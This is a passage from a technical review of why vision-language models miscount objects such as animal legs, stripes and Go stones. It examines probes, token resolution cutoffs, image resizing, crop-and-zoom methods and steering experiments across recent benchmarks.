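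A more specialised kind of training data had a much larger effect on VLMBias scores. Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to mark the location of each object it counts, got 74.4% of the animal questions right, while the five large models averaged 2.1%. This also shows that the pictures contain enough detail for a small model to find the extra leg.

### Overridden evidence and blurred evidence

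When a model answers that an animal altered to have five legs has four, there are two possible explanations. The model's internal vectors may have represented five legs clearly, but the learned expectation of four overrode them. Or the vectors may have been too imprecise to distinguish four legs from five, so the model defaulted to the expected number. More training on unusual pictures could help in the first case, but in the second the model also needs visual features that distinguish the two.

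The answer alone can't settle this, as an experiment with people shows. Vo and colleagues showed animal pictures to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, people gave the right number for half of the altered animals and the familiar number for about a third. After 2 seconds, they gave the right number 93.8% of the time and the familiar number 5% of the time. Their knowledge of animals was the same throughout, and they fell back on it when they had not seen enough.

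A neutral object can serve as a control to separate the two explanations if its parts are as small and closely spaced as the legs but don't come in a familiar number. If a model counts these parts correctly but still gives the wrong number of legs, expectation is overriding usable visual evidence. If it miscounts both, the visual evidence may be too poor, or the model may be unable to count the parts.

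Vo and colleagues ran a version of this control, but only on one small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter language model. They trained linear probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, and pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five, then compared the probes' answers with the model's.

| | Animals, 4 or 5 legs (%) | Rectangles, 4 or 5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
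| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although the probe could tell them apart. The researchers conclude that language models override visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The results on the rectangles partly support this, since the model did better without a familiar number to fall back on. But it still did badly on them, with answers 34 points less accurate than the encoder probe, and expectation can't explain that gap. On the animals, the gap was 46 points. Much of this model's problem therefore seems to be a general failure to turn what the encoder represents into a number.

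The comparison has two other weaknesses. Plain rectangles are easier to tell apart than legs in a landscape, so the control does not match the animals in difficulty. Also, the study used an image generator to edit the five-legged animals but not the four-legged ones, so the probe may have partly detected traces of editing. The rectangles do not have this problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a newer study, also found usable counts inside a much larger model. It recovered the number of items of each colour from the image tokens that Qwen3.5-27B passes to its language model.

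Vo and colleagues did not run the rectangle control on the five large models. Their closest test used grids with invented patterns, which no model could have memorised. The models still followed the surrounding pattern in 43.5% of their answers, so an expectation can also come from the picture itself. Another 34.1% of the answers were neither correct nor consistent with the pattern, which suggests that the models also have trouble with counting itself.

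Models can give habitual answers for plain objects too. In *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to count identical cubes or spheres in short videos, with every number equally common. No model was exactly right more than 27.6% of the time, and each gave its own set of numbers too often. Cubes have no usual number, so these habits can't come from knowledge of the subject. The models seem instead to guess when they can't count the objects. The videos are harder than still pictures, though, because objects move in and out of view.

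Enlarging a picture is another way to test for blurred evidence, since it gives the model more tokens for each detail without changing the familiar subject. In VLMBias, accuracy rose only from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1,152, and Vo and colleagues took this as evidence that missing detail was not the problem. But 1,152 pixels can still be too few. *ResVision* describes a VLMBias photograph of that width in which a model counted three stripes on a shoe, then four once the photograph was enlarged. It also reports results for four recent models on up to 400 of the benchmark's questions, after enlarging each picture according to how fine its detail was.

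| Model | VLMBias, original size (%) | VLMBias, enlarged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.2 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.2 | 48.8 |

These models do far better than those of 2025, even on pictures at the original size. Enlarging the pictures added no information, yet it raised two models' scores by 13 and 16 points, so those models must have given some of the familiar answers because they could not use the detail at the original size. The other two models hardly improved, and all four still got at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

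*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested the combined effect of a finer view of the image and a step-by-step counting procedure. On 128 VLMBias questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.7%, compared with 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Giving Qwen a finer view of each picture raised its score to 78.4%, and also adding the counting procedure to the request raised it to 87.0%. The procedure added no visual detail, so for about 11 of the 128 questions the model already had usable evidence but needed a prompt to use it.

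Instructions to locate each leg and then count had barely helped the 2025 models, so newer training may have made such instructions more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions from VLMBias and four other benchmarks raised Qwen's score only to 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues had more success by measuring how the procedure changed the model's internal vectors and adjusting a small part of its weights to produce the same change. With the finer view also built in, the model scored 91.1% without added instructions.

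## Stripes on a shoe: the effect of image tokens and resolution

Enlarging the VLMBias pictures raised some models' scores even though it added no new detail. One example is the shoe on which a model counted three stripes before enlargement and four after. The shoe's altered logo has four white stripes, but the shoe is only 63 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,152 by 750 pixels. *ResVision* enlarged the whole photograph to four times its width and height using bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the pixels around it, so everything in the large version came from the small one.

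The fineness of a pattern can be expressed in cycles per token, the number of repetitions that fit across the width of one image token. On the shoe, a stripe and the gap beside it make one repetition. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the shoe spans about two tokens, and its stripes have a frequency of

$$\frac{4 \times 32}{63} = 2.03 \text{ cycles per token}$$

In the enlarged photograph, the shoe is 252 pixels wide and spans about eight tokens, so the stripes' frequency falls to 2.03 / 4 = 0.51 cycles per token. The researchers measured a cutoff of 0.77 cycles per token for Qwen3.8's vision encoder, above which the tokens preserve patterns poorly. Enlarging the photograph therefore moved the stripes' frequency from far above the cutoff to below it.

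### How fine a pattern a token preserves

To find the cutoff, the researchers tested how well they could reconstruct a 32-by-32-pixel region from the vector of its image token. They trained linear decoders on 2,560 regions and tested them on another 512, looking at each spatial frequency separately. They measured R², the share of the variation in the original pixels that the reconstruction accounts for, and defined the cutoff as the frequency at which it first drops to 0.50.

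The researchers repeated this at earlier points in the encoder. Just after the patches become vectors, the decoders still worked at 16 cycles per token, the finest pattern that 32 pixels can hold. With the merger but no attention layers, the cutoff was 8.63 cycles per token. With the full encoder it was 0.77, or one repeat about every 42 pixels. Most of the loss therefore comes from the attention layers, not from merging four patches into one token.

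A second test used pairs of gratings, patterns of smooth light and dark stripes. One grating in each pair was shifted by half a cycle, so it had light stripes where the other had dark ones. The researchers compared the resulting vectors by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. At two cycles per token, about as fine as the stripes on the shoe, the distance was 1.42 just after the patches became vectors. The encoder reduced it to 0.07, so the finished tokens for the two patterns were nearly identical.

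Neither test shows that the number of stripes is lost. Two opposite gratings have the same number of stripes, so a model could fail to distinguish them and still count correctly. The cutoff applies only to what a linear decoder can reconstruct from a single token, and the encoder may represent fine detail in other ways.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made hybrid pictures that combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine structure of another. They put the dividing line at 15% of the highest frequency the picture could hold, which is about 2.4 cycles per token if a token covers 32 pixels. When asked which object the picture showed, Qwen3.5-9B chose the one in fine detail 44% of the time, compared with 20.5% for people. This is some evidence that patterns three times finer than the cutoff can influence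 a model's answer. One possible reason is that the encoder converts thin edges into coarser information about where an outline runs.

Fine patterns seem to make counting harder. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that errors increased when researchers added stripes, checkerboards or concentric rings to simple pictures. But these patterns also make it harder to separate objects from the background, so we can't attribute the increase to the cutoff alone.

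### Objects that share a token

The position of a pattern on the token grid also affects its representation. When the ResVision researchers slid a 14-pixel pattern from the centre of one token to the centre of the next, the similarity between its features before and after the move fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Averaging the two neighbouring tokens raised the similarity to 0.80. When they placed three objects on two tokens, with the token boundary running through the middle object, that object's features became 57% less distinct from those of its neighbours.

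To test counting itself, the researchers drew a row of clear shapes, each 10 to 12 pixels wide, on a strip ten tokens long. They varied the number of shapes from 6 to 20, trained a linear probe to identify the number from the image tokens, and compared the probe's answers with the model's.

| Shapes on ten tokens | Probe on the image tokens (% correct) | Model's answer (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
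| 6 or 8 | 100 | 93.3 to 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 26.7 |
| 12, 15, 18 or 20 | 100 | 0 |

The scores of 93.3% and 26.7% match 14 and 4 correct answers out of 15, so the test may have been small. Even so, a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The strip with 20 shapes has two shapes per token, almost the same density as the stripes on the shoe, yet the probe identified the number every time. So the count can be recoverable from the tokens even when the pattern is too fine for a linear decoder to reconstruct. If the same is true of the shoe, the model's error on the shoe isn't due to detail missing from the tokens.

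However, the probe may have relied on the total area covered instead of on separate shapes, because more shapes cover more of the strip and there were only seven possible counts. A comparison with fewer but larger shapes covering the same area would distinguish the two explanations.

According to the researchers, the model fails because shapes within the same token share one position code. As the model counts step by step, its attention moves along the row by roughly one token column per number. When there are more shapes than columns, there aren't enough separate positions for all of them. In one example with 18 shapes on 12 tokens, the peak of attention reached column 10 at the fifteenth number and stayed there for the rest of the count.

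This example doesn't fit the explanation very well. If attention had moved a full column with each number, it would have reached the end of the row by the twelfth number. If it had followed the shapes, and they were evenly spaced, it would have been at about column 10 when it reached the fifteenth shape, which is where the researchers found it. The model therefore seems to have followed the shapes for most of the row and lost track of them near the end. That would be enough to make the count wrong, but it is a different error from advancing one column per number. A direct test would be to give shapes in the same token different coordinates and see whether the model's answers improve.

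Sharing tokens can't be the only problem, because models also miss objects that are larger than a token. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, asked models to mark the centre of every target in a picture. They kept the targets at the same size, between 1.25 and 1.43 tokens wide for most models, and varied how many there were. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. Newer commercial models did much better, with GPT-5.6 finding 99% of the 96 targets and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all of them. (In one of their Go-board tests, Pang and colleagues made the stones 32 pixels wide to line them up with the tokens, which removes token sharing as a factor.)

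### Size, spacing and position in CountingTricks

*Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs* (Le, Irawan and Vo, 2026) varies the position, size and spacing of objects separately. Its benchmark, CountingTricks, has computer-drawn pictures of 3 to 12 squares, triangles or circles in 32 layouts. The paper tests ten open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters on 1,000 pictures of each layout.

| Layout | Average accuracy of the ten models (%) |
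| --- | --- |
| Small shapes centred inside a patch | 39.1 |
| Small shapes centred on a vertical line between patches | 43.4 |
| Small shapes centred on a horizontal line between patches | 42.1 |
| Small shapes centred where four patches meet | 45.5 |
| Circles 2.5 to 4 patches wide | 49.4 to 53.7 |
| Shapes that touch or nearly touch | 10.9 to 28.2 |

Le and colleagues meant the corner where four patches meet to be the worst position, but the models did better there than with shapes inside a single patch. Much of the boundary positions' advantage comes from one model, InternVL3-8B, which scored 13.2% with shapes inside a patch and 44.5% with shapes on a vertical line. Without that model, the averages for the four positions are 42.0%, 43.3%, 42.1% and 46.6%, so there is still no sign that boundaries lower scores. Boundaries may change an object's features, as ResVision found, without making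 it harder to count. The ten models also divide pictures differently, so a shape that lies on a boundary for one model may lie inside a patch for another.

Size made more difference, but larger shapes didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 56.3% with small shapes to 80.0% with the largest circles, while Phi-4-Multimodal's fell from 71.4% to 41.0%. Even at the best size, the ten models together got almost half of their answers wrong. There were at most 12 objects to count and each was several patches wide, so low resolution can't be the main cause of these models' errors.

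Shapes that touched were much harder to count than separate ones. Le and colleagues suggest that the encoder can't resolve very small gaps between objects, which would be a failure of individuation.

They also found errors that depended on the number itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never counted 11 objects correctly but was right for 20.1% of the pictures with 12. Crowding can't explain this, since 12 objects are at least as crowded as 11. Le and colleagues attribute it to the language model's tendency to produce some number words more than others.

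To locate the failure inside the models, Le and colleagues trained small object detectors on vectors from the encoder, the projector (the network that passes image tokens to the language model) and the language model. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Average precision fell from 0.705 at the projector to 0.372 in the language model for Qwen3-VL, and from 0.554 to 0.282 for Qwen2.5-VL. They conclude that the image tokens contain good evidence about the objects and that the language model loses much of it.

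The drop shows that the objects' locations become harder to recover, but the language model may still represent how many there are. If it had already computed a total of seven, it would no longer need each object's exact outline, and a detector would then do badly even though the count was intact.

Le and colleagues also found that only about 11% of the models' attention went to image tokens, with the rest going to text. To test whether this mattered, they trained three models with a penalty whenever the image's share of attention fell below 40%. Compared with the same training without the penalty, accuracy on drawn circles rose from 84.9% to 85.2% for Ovis 2.5 and fell from 63.1% to 53.7% for InternVL3.5. Qwen3-VL improved from 18.2% to 30.4%, but it had scored 48.1% before any of this training. Making a model attend more to the image does not reliably help, perhaps because the penalty changes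 how much attention the image gets but not which parts of the image get it.

### Enlarging the whole picture

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the picture so that each object covers more tokens. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, models with 8 billion parameters improved on several benchmarks when they received more image tokens for the same pictures. The drawback is that doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens. The photograph of the shoe takes about 840 tokens at its original size and about 13,500 at four times the width and height.

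The ResVision researchers therefore choose a different enlargement for each picture, depending on how much fine detail it has. They call this Spectrum-Matched Resizing. The program converts the picture to greyscale, divides it into blocks of 64 by 64 pixels and keeps the quarter of the blocks with the most variation, so that blank areas count for less. It then uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into patterns of different fineness, to find the frequency below which 90% of the variation lies. The scale *s* is the enlargement that brings this frequency down to the cutoff:

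$$s = \frac{p \times f_{90}}{f_c}$$

Here *p* is the width of a token in pixels (32), *f*₉₀ is the frequency the program found, in cycles per pixel, and *f*c is the cutoff of 0.77 cycles per token. A token budget sets an upper and a lower limit on *s*. For a picture of width *W* and height *H* and a budget of *N* tokens, the upper limit is

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{N \times p^2}{W \times H}}$$

Suppose *f*₉₀ is 0.05 cycles per pixel in the 800 × 800 pixel photograph of the spoons. The scale is then 32 × 0.05 / 0.77 = 2.08, and the number of tokens rises from 625 to about 2,700, which is within the researchers' usual budget of 4,096.

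With the same budget, the photograph of the shoe can be enlarged at most 2.2 times. That lowers the frequency of the stripes from 2.03 to 0.92 cycles per token, which is still above the cutoff. The automatic method therefore can't reach the fourfold enlargement that led to the right answer.

The researchers tested the method on 29 benchmarks with 11,221 questions in total. It raised the average score of all four models, but its effect varied widely across benchmarks.

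| Model | All 29 benchmarks (points) | BabyVision (points) | CountQA (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +2.66 | +23.7 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +2.23 | +24.0 | −3.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +0.83 | +10.1 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.73 | +19.0 | −0.8 |

Enlarging the picture improved scores on BabyVision about as much as running code does for many models, so some of the benefit of code on that benchmark may come simply from the larger picture. But it barely improved scores on CountQA, which tests counting objects in cluttered scenes.

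For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the researchers also compared accuracy with the number of tokens. The first column shows the percentage of the variation that resizing brings below the cutoff.

| Resizing | Average tokens per question | Average score on 29 benchmarks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,389 | 72.84 |
| Matched to 50% | 1,522 | 73.40 |
| Matched to 80% | 2,563 | 74.80 |
| Matched to 90% | 3,352 | 75.50 |
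| Every picture resized to 4,096 image tokens | 5,575 | 75.10 |

Matching the size to the picture scores only 0.40 points higher than giving every picture the same large number of tokens, so its main advantage is that it uses 40% fewer tokens. It still needs about 2.4 times as many tokens as the original pictures. Raising the budget to 4,608 tokens gave a slightly lower average score of 75.27%.

*PhysCount* (2026), which tests whether models count physical objects or their appearances in a picture, also found that the benefit of higher resolution levels off. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 21.04 to 28.84 as resolution increased, with most of the gain coming before the highest setting.

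### Zooming in on part of the picture

With crop-and-zoom, a model selects a region and receives an enlarged view of it, which gives that region more tokens without enlarging the rest of the image. It can also recover detail that a company's software removed before the model received the picture. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Under Claude's image limits, the car shrinks to about 6 pixels. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph as too large.

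A zoom can therefore help by supplying new pixels or by spreading the same pixels over more tokens. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects using questions that three open models got wrong on the full picture but right after a zoom into the correct region. It replaced the zoomed view with an enlargement of the pixels the model had already received. When the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, this fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. In most of these errors, as with the shoe, the pixels had therefore reached the encoder, but the model could not use them at that size.

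New pixels were necessary to correct 23% to 50% of the errors in these heavily shrunken pictures, and 12% to 23% when the first view had a quarter of the original's pixels. Objects had to be enlarged 6 to 12 times in width and height to get most of the benefit, which means 36 to 144 times as many tokens for the enlarged region. Enlarging a whole photograph by that much would rarely be practical.

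These results cover only errors that zooming in can fix, and Ge and colleagues told the models where to look. When the models chose the region themselves in the most heavily shrunken pictures, it contained the target in only 19% to 62% of cases.

Zooming in on the wrong region helps little. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 70.4% of questions about objects' attributes without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop and 85.2% with a crop chosen by the paper's method. Training can improve the choice of crop. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trained a small network to select the crop that most helped a model produce the correct answer, and InternVL2.5-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.25% to 64.29%.

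Vohra and Xu compared two ways of showing a model parts of a photograph separately, using 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. When they divided each photograph into up to nine tiles and sent them with an overview, accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for two Claude and two Gemini models. When the model instead chose one region to enlarge, scores were at most 2.5 points lower than with tiles, and slightly higher for Gemini. This method used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling. Tiles also improved accuracy on the photographs that Claude received at full size, by 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

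Tiles are riskier for counting, because an object on the edge between two tiles can be missed or counted twice. Shi and colleagues recommend overlapping the tiles by the width of one object, so that every object appears whole in at least one tile. Their method raised the share of symbols that Gemini 3.8 found in architectural drawings from 62% to 90%, using 7.6 times as many tokens. But an object in the overlap can appear in two tiles, so the program has to remove duplicates before adding up the results.

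A crop also removes the surroundings. In *Look Where It Counts*, a tight crop around the relevant objects gave 72.4% on questions about relative position, while the looser crop the method selected gave 80.3%. ResVision found a related effect inside the encoder. It cut out smaller and smaller regions around the same spot, without enlarging them, and tried to match the token for that spot to its place in the full picture. The rate of correct matches fell from 100% to 28% with the smallest crop, which was two tokens on a side. The encoder's attention layers mix in information from the surroundings, so the same pixels produce a different token when the surroundings are gone.

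To solve this, the researchers return the full picture along with every crop and mark where the crop came from. In one test question, the model had to count the vertical lines in cell D6 of a table. Given only an enlarged crop, it could read the lines but not the row and column labels, and it answered 2, 4 and 3 in three attempts. With both views, it gave the correct answer, 3, every time.

Across the 29 benchmarks, adding the full view to each crop raised average scores by 1.10 to 1.97 points compared with VISTA, an existing crop-and-zoom method. Combining it with the automatic resizing raised them by 1.50 to 4.83 points. The combined method took 7% to 36% longer than answering from a single view, and each reply used tokens for the full view as well as the crop.

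### Why the gains are not larger

Part of the answer is that some of the 29 benchmarks depend less on fine detail. The researchers put 11 in this group, including tests of medicine, Chinese culture and general knowledge. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, resizing raised the average on these 11 by 0.75 points, compared with 3.83 points on the other 18. On five benchmarks that require close inspection, resizing raised the average by 5.26 points for Kimi K3 and 8.88 for Qwen3.8.

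Larger pictures can also make a model less accurate. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged pictures by 1.5 to 6 times without adding detail. Across these sizes, Qwen3-VL-8B kept an average of 68% of its originally correct answers and corrected about 40% of its wrong ones. Average accuracy hides most of these changes because the gains and losses partly cancel out. Schild and de Melo suggest that models work best at the density of detail they saw in training, and that attention spreads too thinly over very long sequences of tokens. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's score for finding symbols fell from 0.89 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they sent large drawings in its high-resolution mode.

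Neither reason fully explains the results on CountQA, which tests counting, not general knowledge. Even with crops and the full view, the four models' scores changed by only −2.8 to +2.8 points compared with VISTA. Either the objects in those pictures are already large enough, or the models fail at a later step that resolution does not affect.

The remaining errors suggest that later steps matter. The ResVision researchers had Kimi K3 sort the mistakes on the five detailed benchmarks by type. With their combined method, errors from skipping objects, counting them twice or adding them up wrongly fell by 36%, more than any other type, but they were still the largest group, with 1,201 of the 3,988 remaining errors. The amount of work in one request may be part of the reason. When Shi and colleagues put eight tiles of a drawing into a single request to GPT-5.6, keeping the symbols the same size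 in tokens, the share of symbols it found fell from 77% to 47%.

Newer models can also pick out finer detail without more tokens. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 receive the same number of tokens per picture, about 1,090, but Gemini 3.8 needed targets to be 0.76 tokens wide to find them reliably, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29. The smallest detail a model can use therefore depends on its design and training as well as the size of its tokens, so the cutoff of 0.77 cycles per token for Qwen3.8 may not apply to other encoders.

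## Stones on a Go board: counts the model holds but does not report

A VLM can miscount even when every object is clearly visible and has its own image token. Pang and colleagues created this situation by training a small VLM from scratch to count black stones in pictures of a Go board. They controlled which numbers the model learned from pictures and which it learned only from text.

### Letters up to 99, stones up to 49

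The model has a two-layer vision encoder and a two-layer language model. The board has 19 by 19 points. Each stone is 14 pixels wide, the same as the encoder's patches, so each of the 361 image tokens corresponds to exactly one point. The board also holds white stones, and their number differs from that of the black stones by up to 30. Without the white stones, the model could estimate the answer from how much of the board the stones cover.

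In the first stage of training, the language model learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string of 361 characters, with counts up to 99. In the second, the whole model learned to count black stones on boards with at most 49 of them, while training on text continued. The model writes its answers digit by digit. By the end, it could answer "75" to a question about letters, but its training had included no picture for which "75" was the right answer.

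The model made no mistakes on boards with up to 49 stones, but was never right on boards with 50 or more. Its accuracy at counting letters stayed at 100% up to 99 letters and collapsed at 100, so it had not learned a general rule for counting text either.

The wrong answers for stones were rarely close to the true count. Most were 49, 5, 6 or blank, which Pang and colleagues interpret as the model falling back on memorised answers. But the 5s and 6s may be the first digits of correct counts. In the picture training, every answer that began with a 5 was the single digit 5, so the model learned to stop after a 5. Given 57 stones, it may produce the 5 and then stop. If so, the 5s should come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones and the 6s from boards with 60 to 69.

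### What the per-stone probe finds

The researchers used their per-stone probe to test whether the encoder still distinguishes the stones on crowded boards. They trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the sum of its detections matched the true count on boards with up to 120. The model's own answers started going wrong at 50 stones.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the encoder distinguishes the stones and that the failure occurs later in the model. That seems right for this model, but the design makes the probe's task very easy. A black stone fills its patch, so a linear classifier could probably detect it from the raw pixels. The probe also processes one token at a time, so having 120 stones on the board instead of 20 hardly affects the result. No two stones share a token, which removes the resolution problem. The experiment therefore can't show how often missing detail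 causes errors in ordinary pictures.

In the masking test, which used boards with up to 49 stones, hiding the tokens of up to four stones almost always lowered the model's answer by exactly the number hidden. Hiding five did so in about three-quarters of cases, perhaps because masking that many tokens disturbs the attention layers in other ways. This is good evidence that the model uses these tokens to count. But the test covers only boards that the model counts correctly, so it doesn't show what happens to the same information when there are 75 stones.

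A comparison task provides some evidence about the larger numbers. The researchers showed the model a board and a string of letters, and trained it to answer "True" if the number of black stones equalled the number of times a certain letter occurred. Again, the training boards had at most 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy declined as the numbers grew and reached the level of guessing above 99. (The paper's introduction mentions matching 110 stones with 110 letters as a success, but the results contradict this.)

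So the model has some usable sense of quantities that it cannot name. How exact that sense must be depends on how much the unequal pairs differed. A rough estimate is enough to tell 75 stones from 40 letters, but telling 75 from 74 takes an exact count.

### Whether the model forms a total

The researchers did the adding, so the hidden number is not evidence that the model contains a total. Pang and colleagues also probed every layer of the language model. They trained these probes on boards with up to 49 stones, tested them on boards with 50 to 99, and reported 100% accuracy at every layer. They conclude that the exact number is present up to the last layer.

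That conclusion goes too far. A classifier trained only on totals up to 49 cannot output "75", so these must again be per-stone detectors whose results the researchers added up. The detectors do rule out the explanation that the language model loses information about individual stones as it passes through the layers. They don't show whether the model represents a total of 75 anywhere, particularly at the last position, where it produces its answer.

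Even a total that a probe finds may not affect the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision encoder to count one to ten black squares and rectangles, which it did with perfect accuracy. They compared linear probes with activation patching, which copies a vector from the model's run on one picture into its run on another to test whether the answer changes. In the last layers, a probe could predict the total from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's vector had no effect on the answer.

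In the middle layers, Huang and Chang found the reverse. Probes on an object's token predicted the total poorly, yet replacing the token could change the answer. When they copied the vector for a square from a picture with two objects into a picture that contained only the square, the model's answer changed from one to two.

VLMs seem to stop using their image tokens before the last layers too. *Counting Circuits* (2026) swapped image tokens within 100 pairs of pictures of black dots in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tokens strongly and stably influenced the count before about layer 15, and the correct number became the top-scoring answer only by layers 27 and 28. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found that swapping image tokens in the final layers no longer changed the answers of models fine-tuned to count. A probe that still detects every stone in those layers may therefore be reading information the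 model no longer uses.

The evidence for a total is better in other models. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, built a tool called CountScope to extract numerical information from individual tokens. They found an internal counter that updates with each item. The model stores the counter's value mainly in the last token or the last region of the picture. They could also transfer this information between contexts. Small counts appeared in lower layers and larger ones in higher layers.

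This counter is more convincing evidence of a total than the per-stone probes, because finding it doesn't require adding anything up outside the model. It also suggests another way for a count to fail, in which the counter skips an item and the total is wrong before the model tries to name it.

### The fractured-magnitude hypothesis

Pang and colleagues explain their results with the fractured-magnitude hypothesis, their term for the idea that a VLM represents quantity separately for pictures and text, with no common number space. A board with 75 stones produces a usable visual quantity, and the language model has a representation of the number 75, but nothing connects the two unless the model has seen them paired in training. The researchers infer that more data alone won't solve the problem and that developers need to build a shared representation into the model.

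Their most direct evidence comes from the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They removed heads one by one to find the smallest set each task needed. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, the sets for counting stones and counting letters shared no heads.

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the language model has only four heads, two in each layer. If each task depended on one head chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. The finding would mean more if each task depended on two heads, since two random pairs would share no heads only one time in six.

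The results of the comparison task also fit the hypothesis poorly. Matching 75 stones with 75 letters requires some connection between the visual quantity and the textual one, and the model did this better than chance for numbers it had never seen in pictures.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned not to begin a two-digit answer with a digit above 4. No such answer appeared during picture training, and the training penalised the model whenever it gave weight to one. That could cause a sudden collapse at 50 even in a model with a single number space. To distinguish the explanations, one could add a few boards from the missing range to the training, such as those with 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 stones. If the model then counted the stones correctly on boards with numbers in between, it probably had a shared representation all along.

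### The same test on Qwen3-VL

Pang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B to see whether a large model fails in the same way. They chose this model because other open models could not count reliably even with fewer than ten stones. They reduced the board to 6 by 6 points, with up to 20 black stones, and again sized each stone to fill one token. They prompted the model to count the stones in each row before giving its final answer.

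The model's accuracy dropped with more than five stones and approached zero by 15, but it stayed above 50% on strings of 36 letters. When the model miscounted letters, it was usually off by one, while its errors with stones were spread widely. The probe's estimate was off by less than 0.1 on average, so the image tokens did distinguish the stones. Probes on the language model's first 40 layers were over 99% accurate, with a slight decline in the last 20 or so.

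This confirms that a large VLM can miscount objects that its image tokens represent clearly. But the cause can't be exactly the same as in the small model, which failed only on numbers that never appeared in its training pictures. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL to count objects, and its training almost certainly included pictures with 6 to 15 of them. Its widely scattered errors could come from adding up the stones incorrectly or from reporting a correct total incorrectly. The row counts in its written answers could help distinguish these causes. If the row counts are right but their sum is wrong, the mistake happened in the addition.

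### Correct counts at the last token

El-Shangiti and colleagues looked directly for a total in the vector at the last text token of the prompt. They tested InternVL2 (1 and 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (2 and 8 billion) on drawings of one to nine shapes. Most of their probes recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%, and those on Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are correct.) Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, which peaked near the end.

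The researchers then asked whether the true count and the model's answer depend on the same directions in the vector. They trained two probes of the same type on the same vectors, one to predict the true count and the other to predict the model's answer. From each probe's weights they took the *k* most important directions, and measured how well the two sets line up with a method called SVCCA:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

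Each ρ is the similarity of one matched pair of directions, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The nonlinear probes scored close to 0, and the linear ones scored higher but still far from 1. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models represent the correct count but read out their answers along directions misaligned with those that encode it.

Probes can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right answer for 92% of the drawings in one set, so the two probes for that set were trained on nearly the same labels. One would expect them to use similar directions. Training two probes on identical labels from different random starting points would show how much of the misalignment comes from training the probes.

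The steering experiment avoids this problem by changing the vector and observing the answer. If *x* is the vector at the last token, *y* the correct count and *ŷ* the model's original answer, the changed vector is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \text{RMS}(x) \cdot \frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

*w* is the probe's weights for a given number, RMS(*x*) is the typical size of the vector's entries, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried this only on InternVL2-1B. Accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak of about 46% on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two of the other three sets. Pushes in random directions did not help, and very strong pushes in the probe's direction made the model worse.

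The direction the probe found can therefore influence the answer but doesn't control it. Even at the best strength, the model got more than half of the drawings wrong.

### How late the fault occurs

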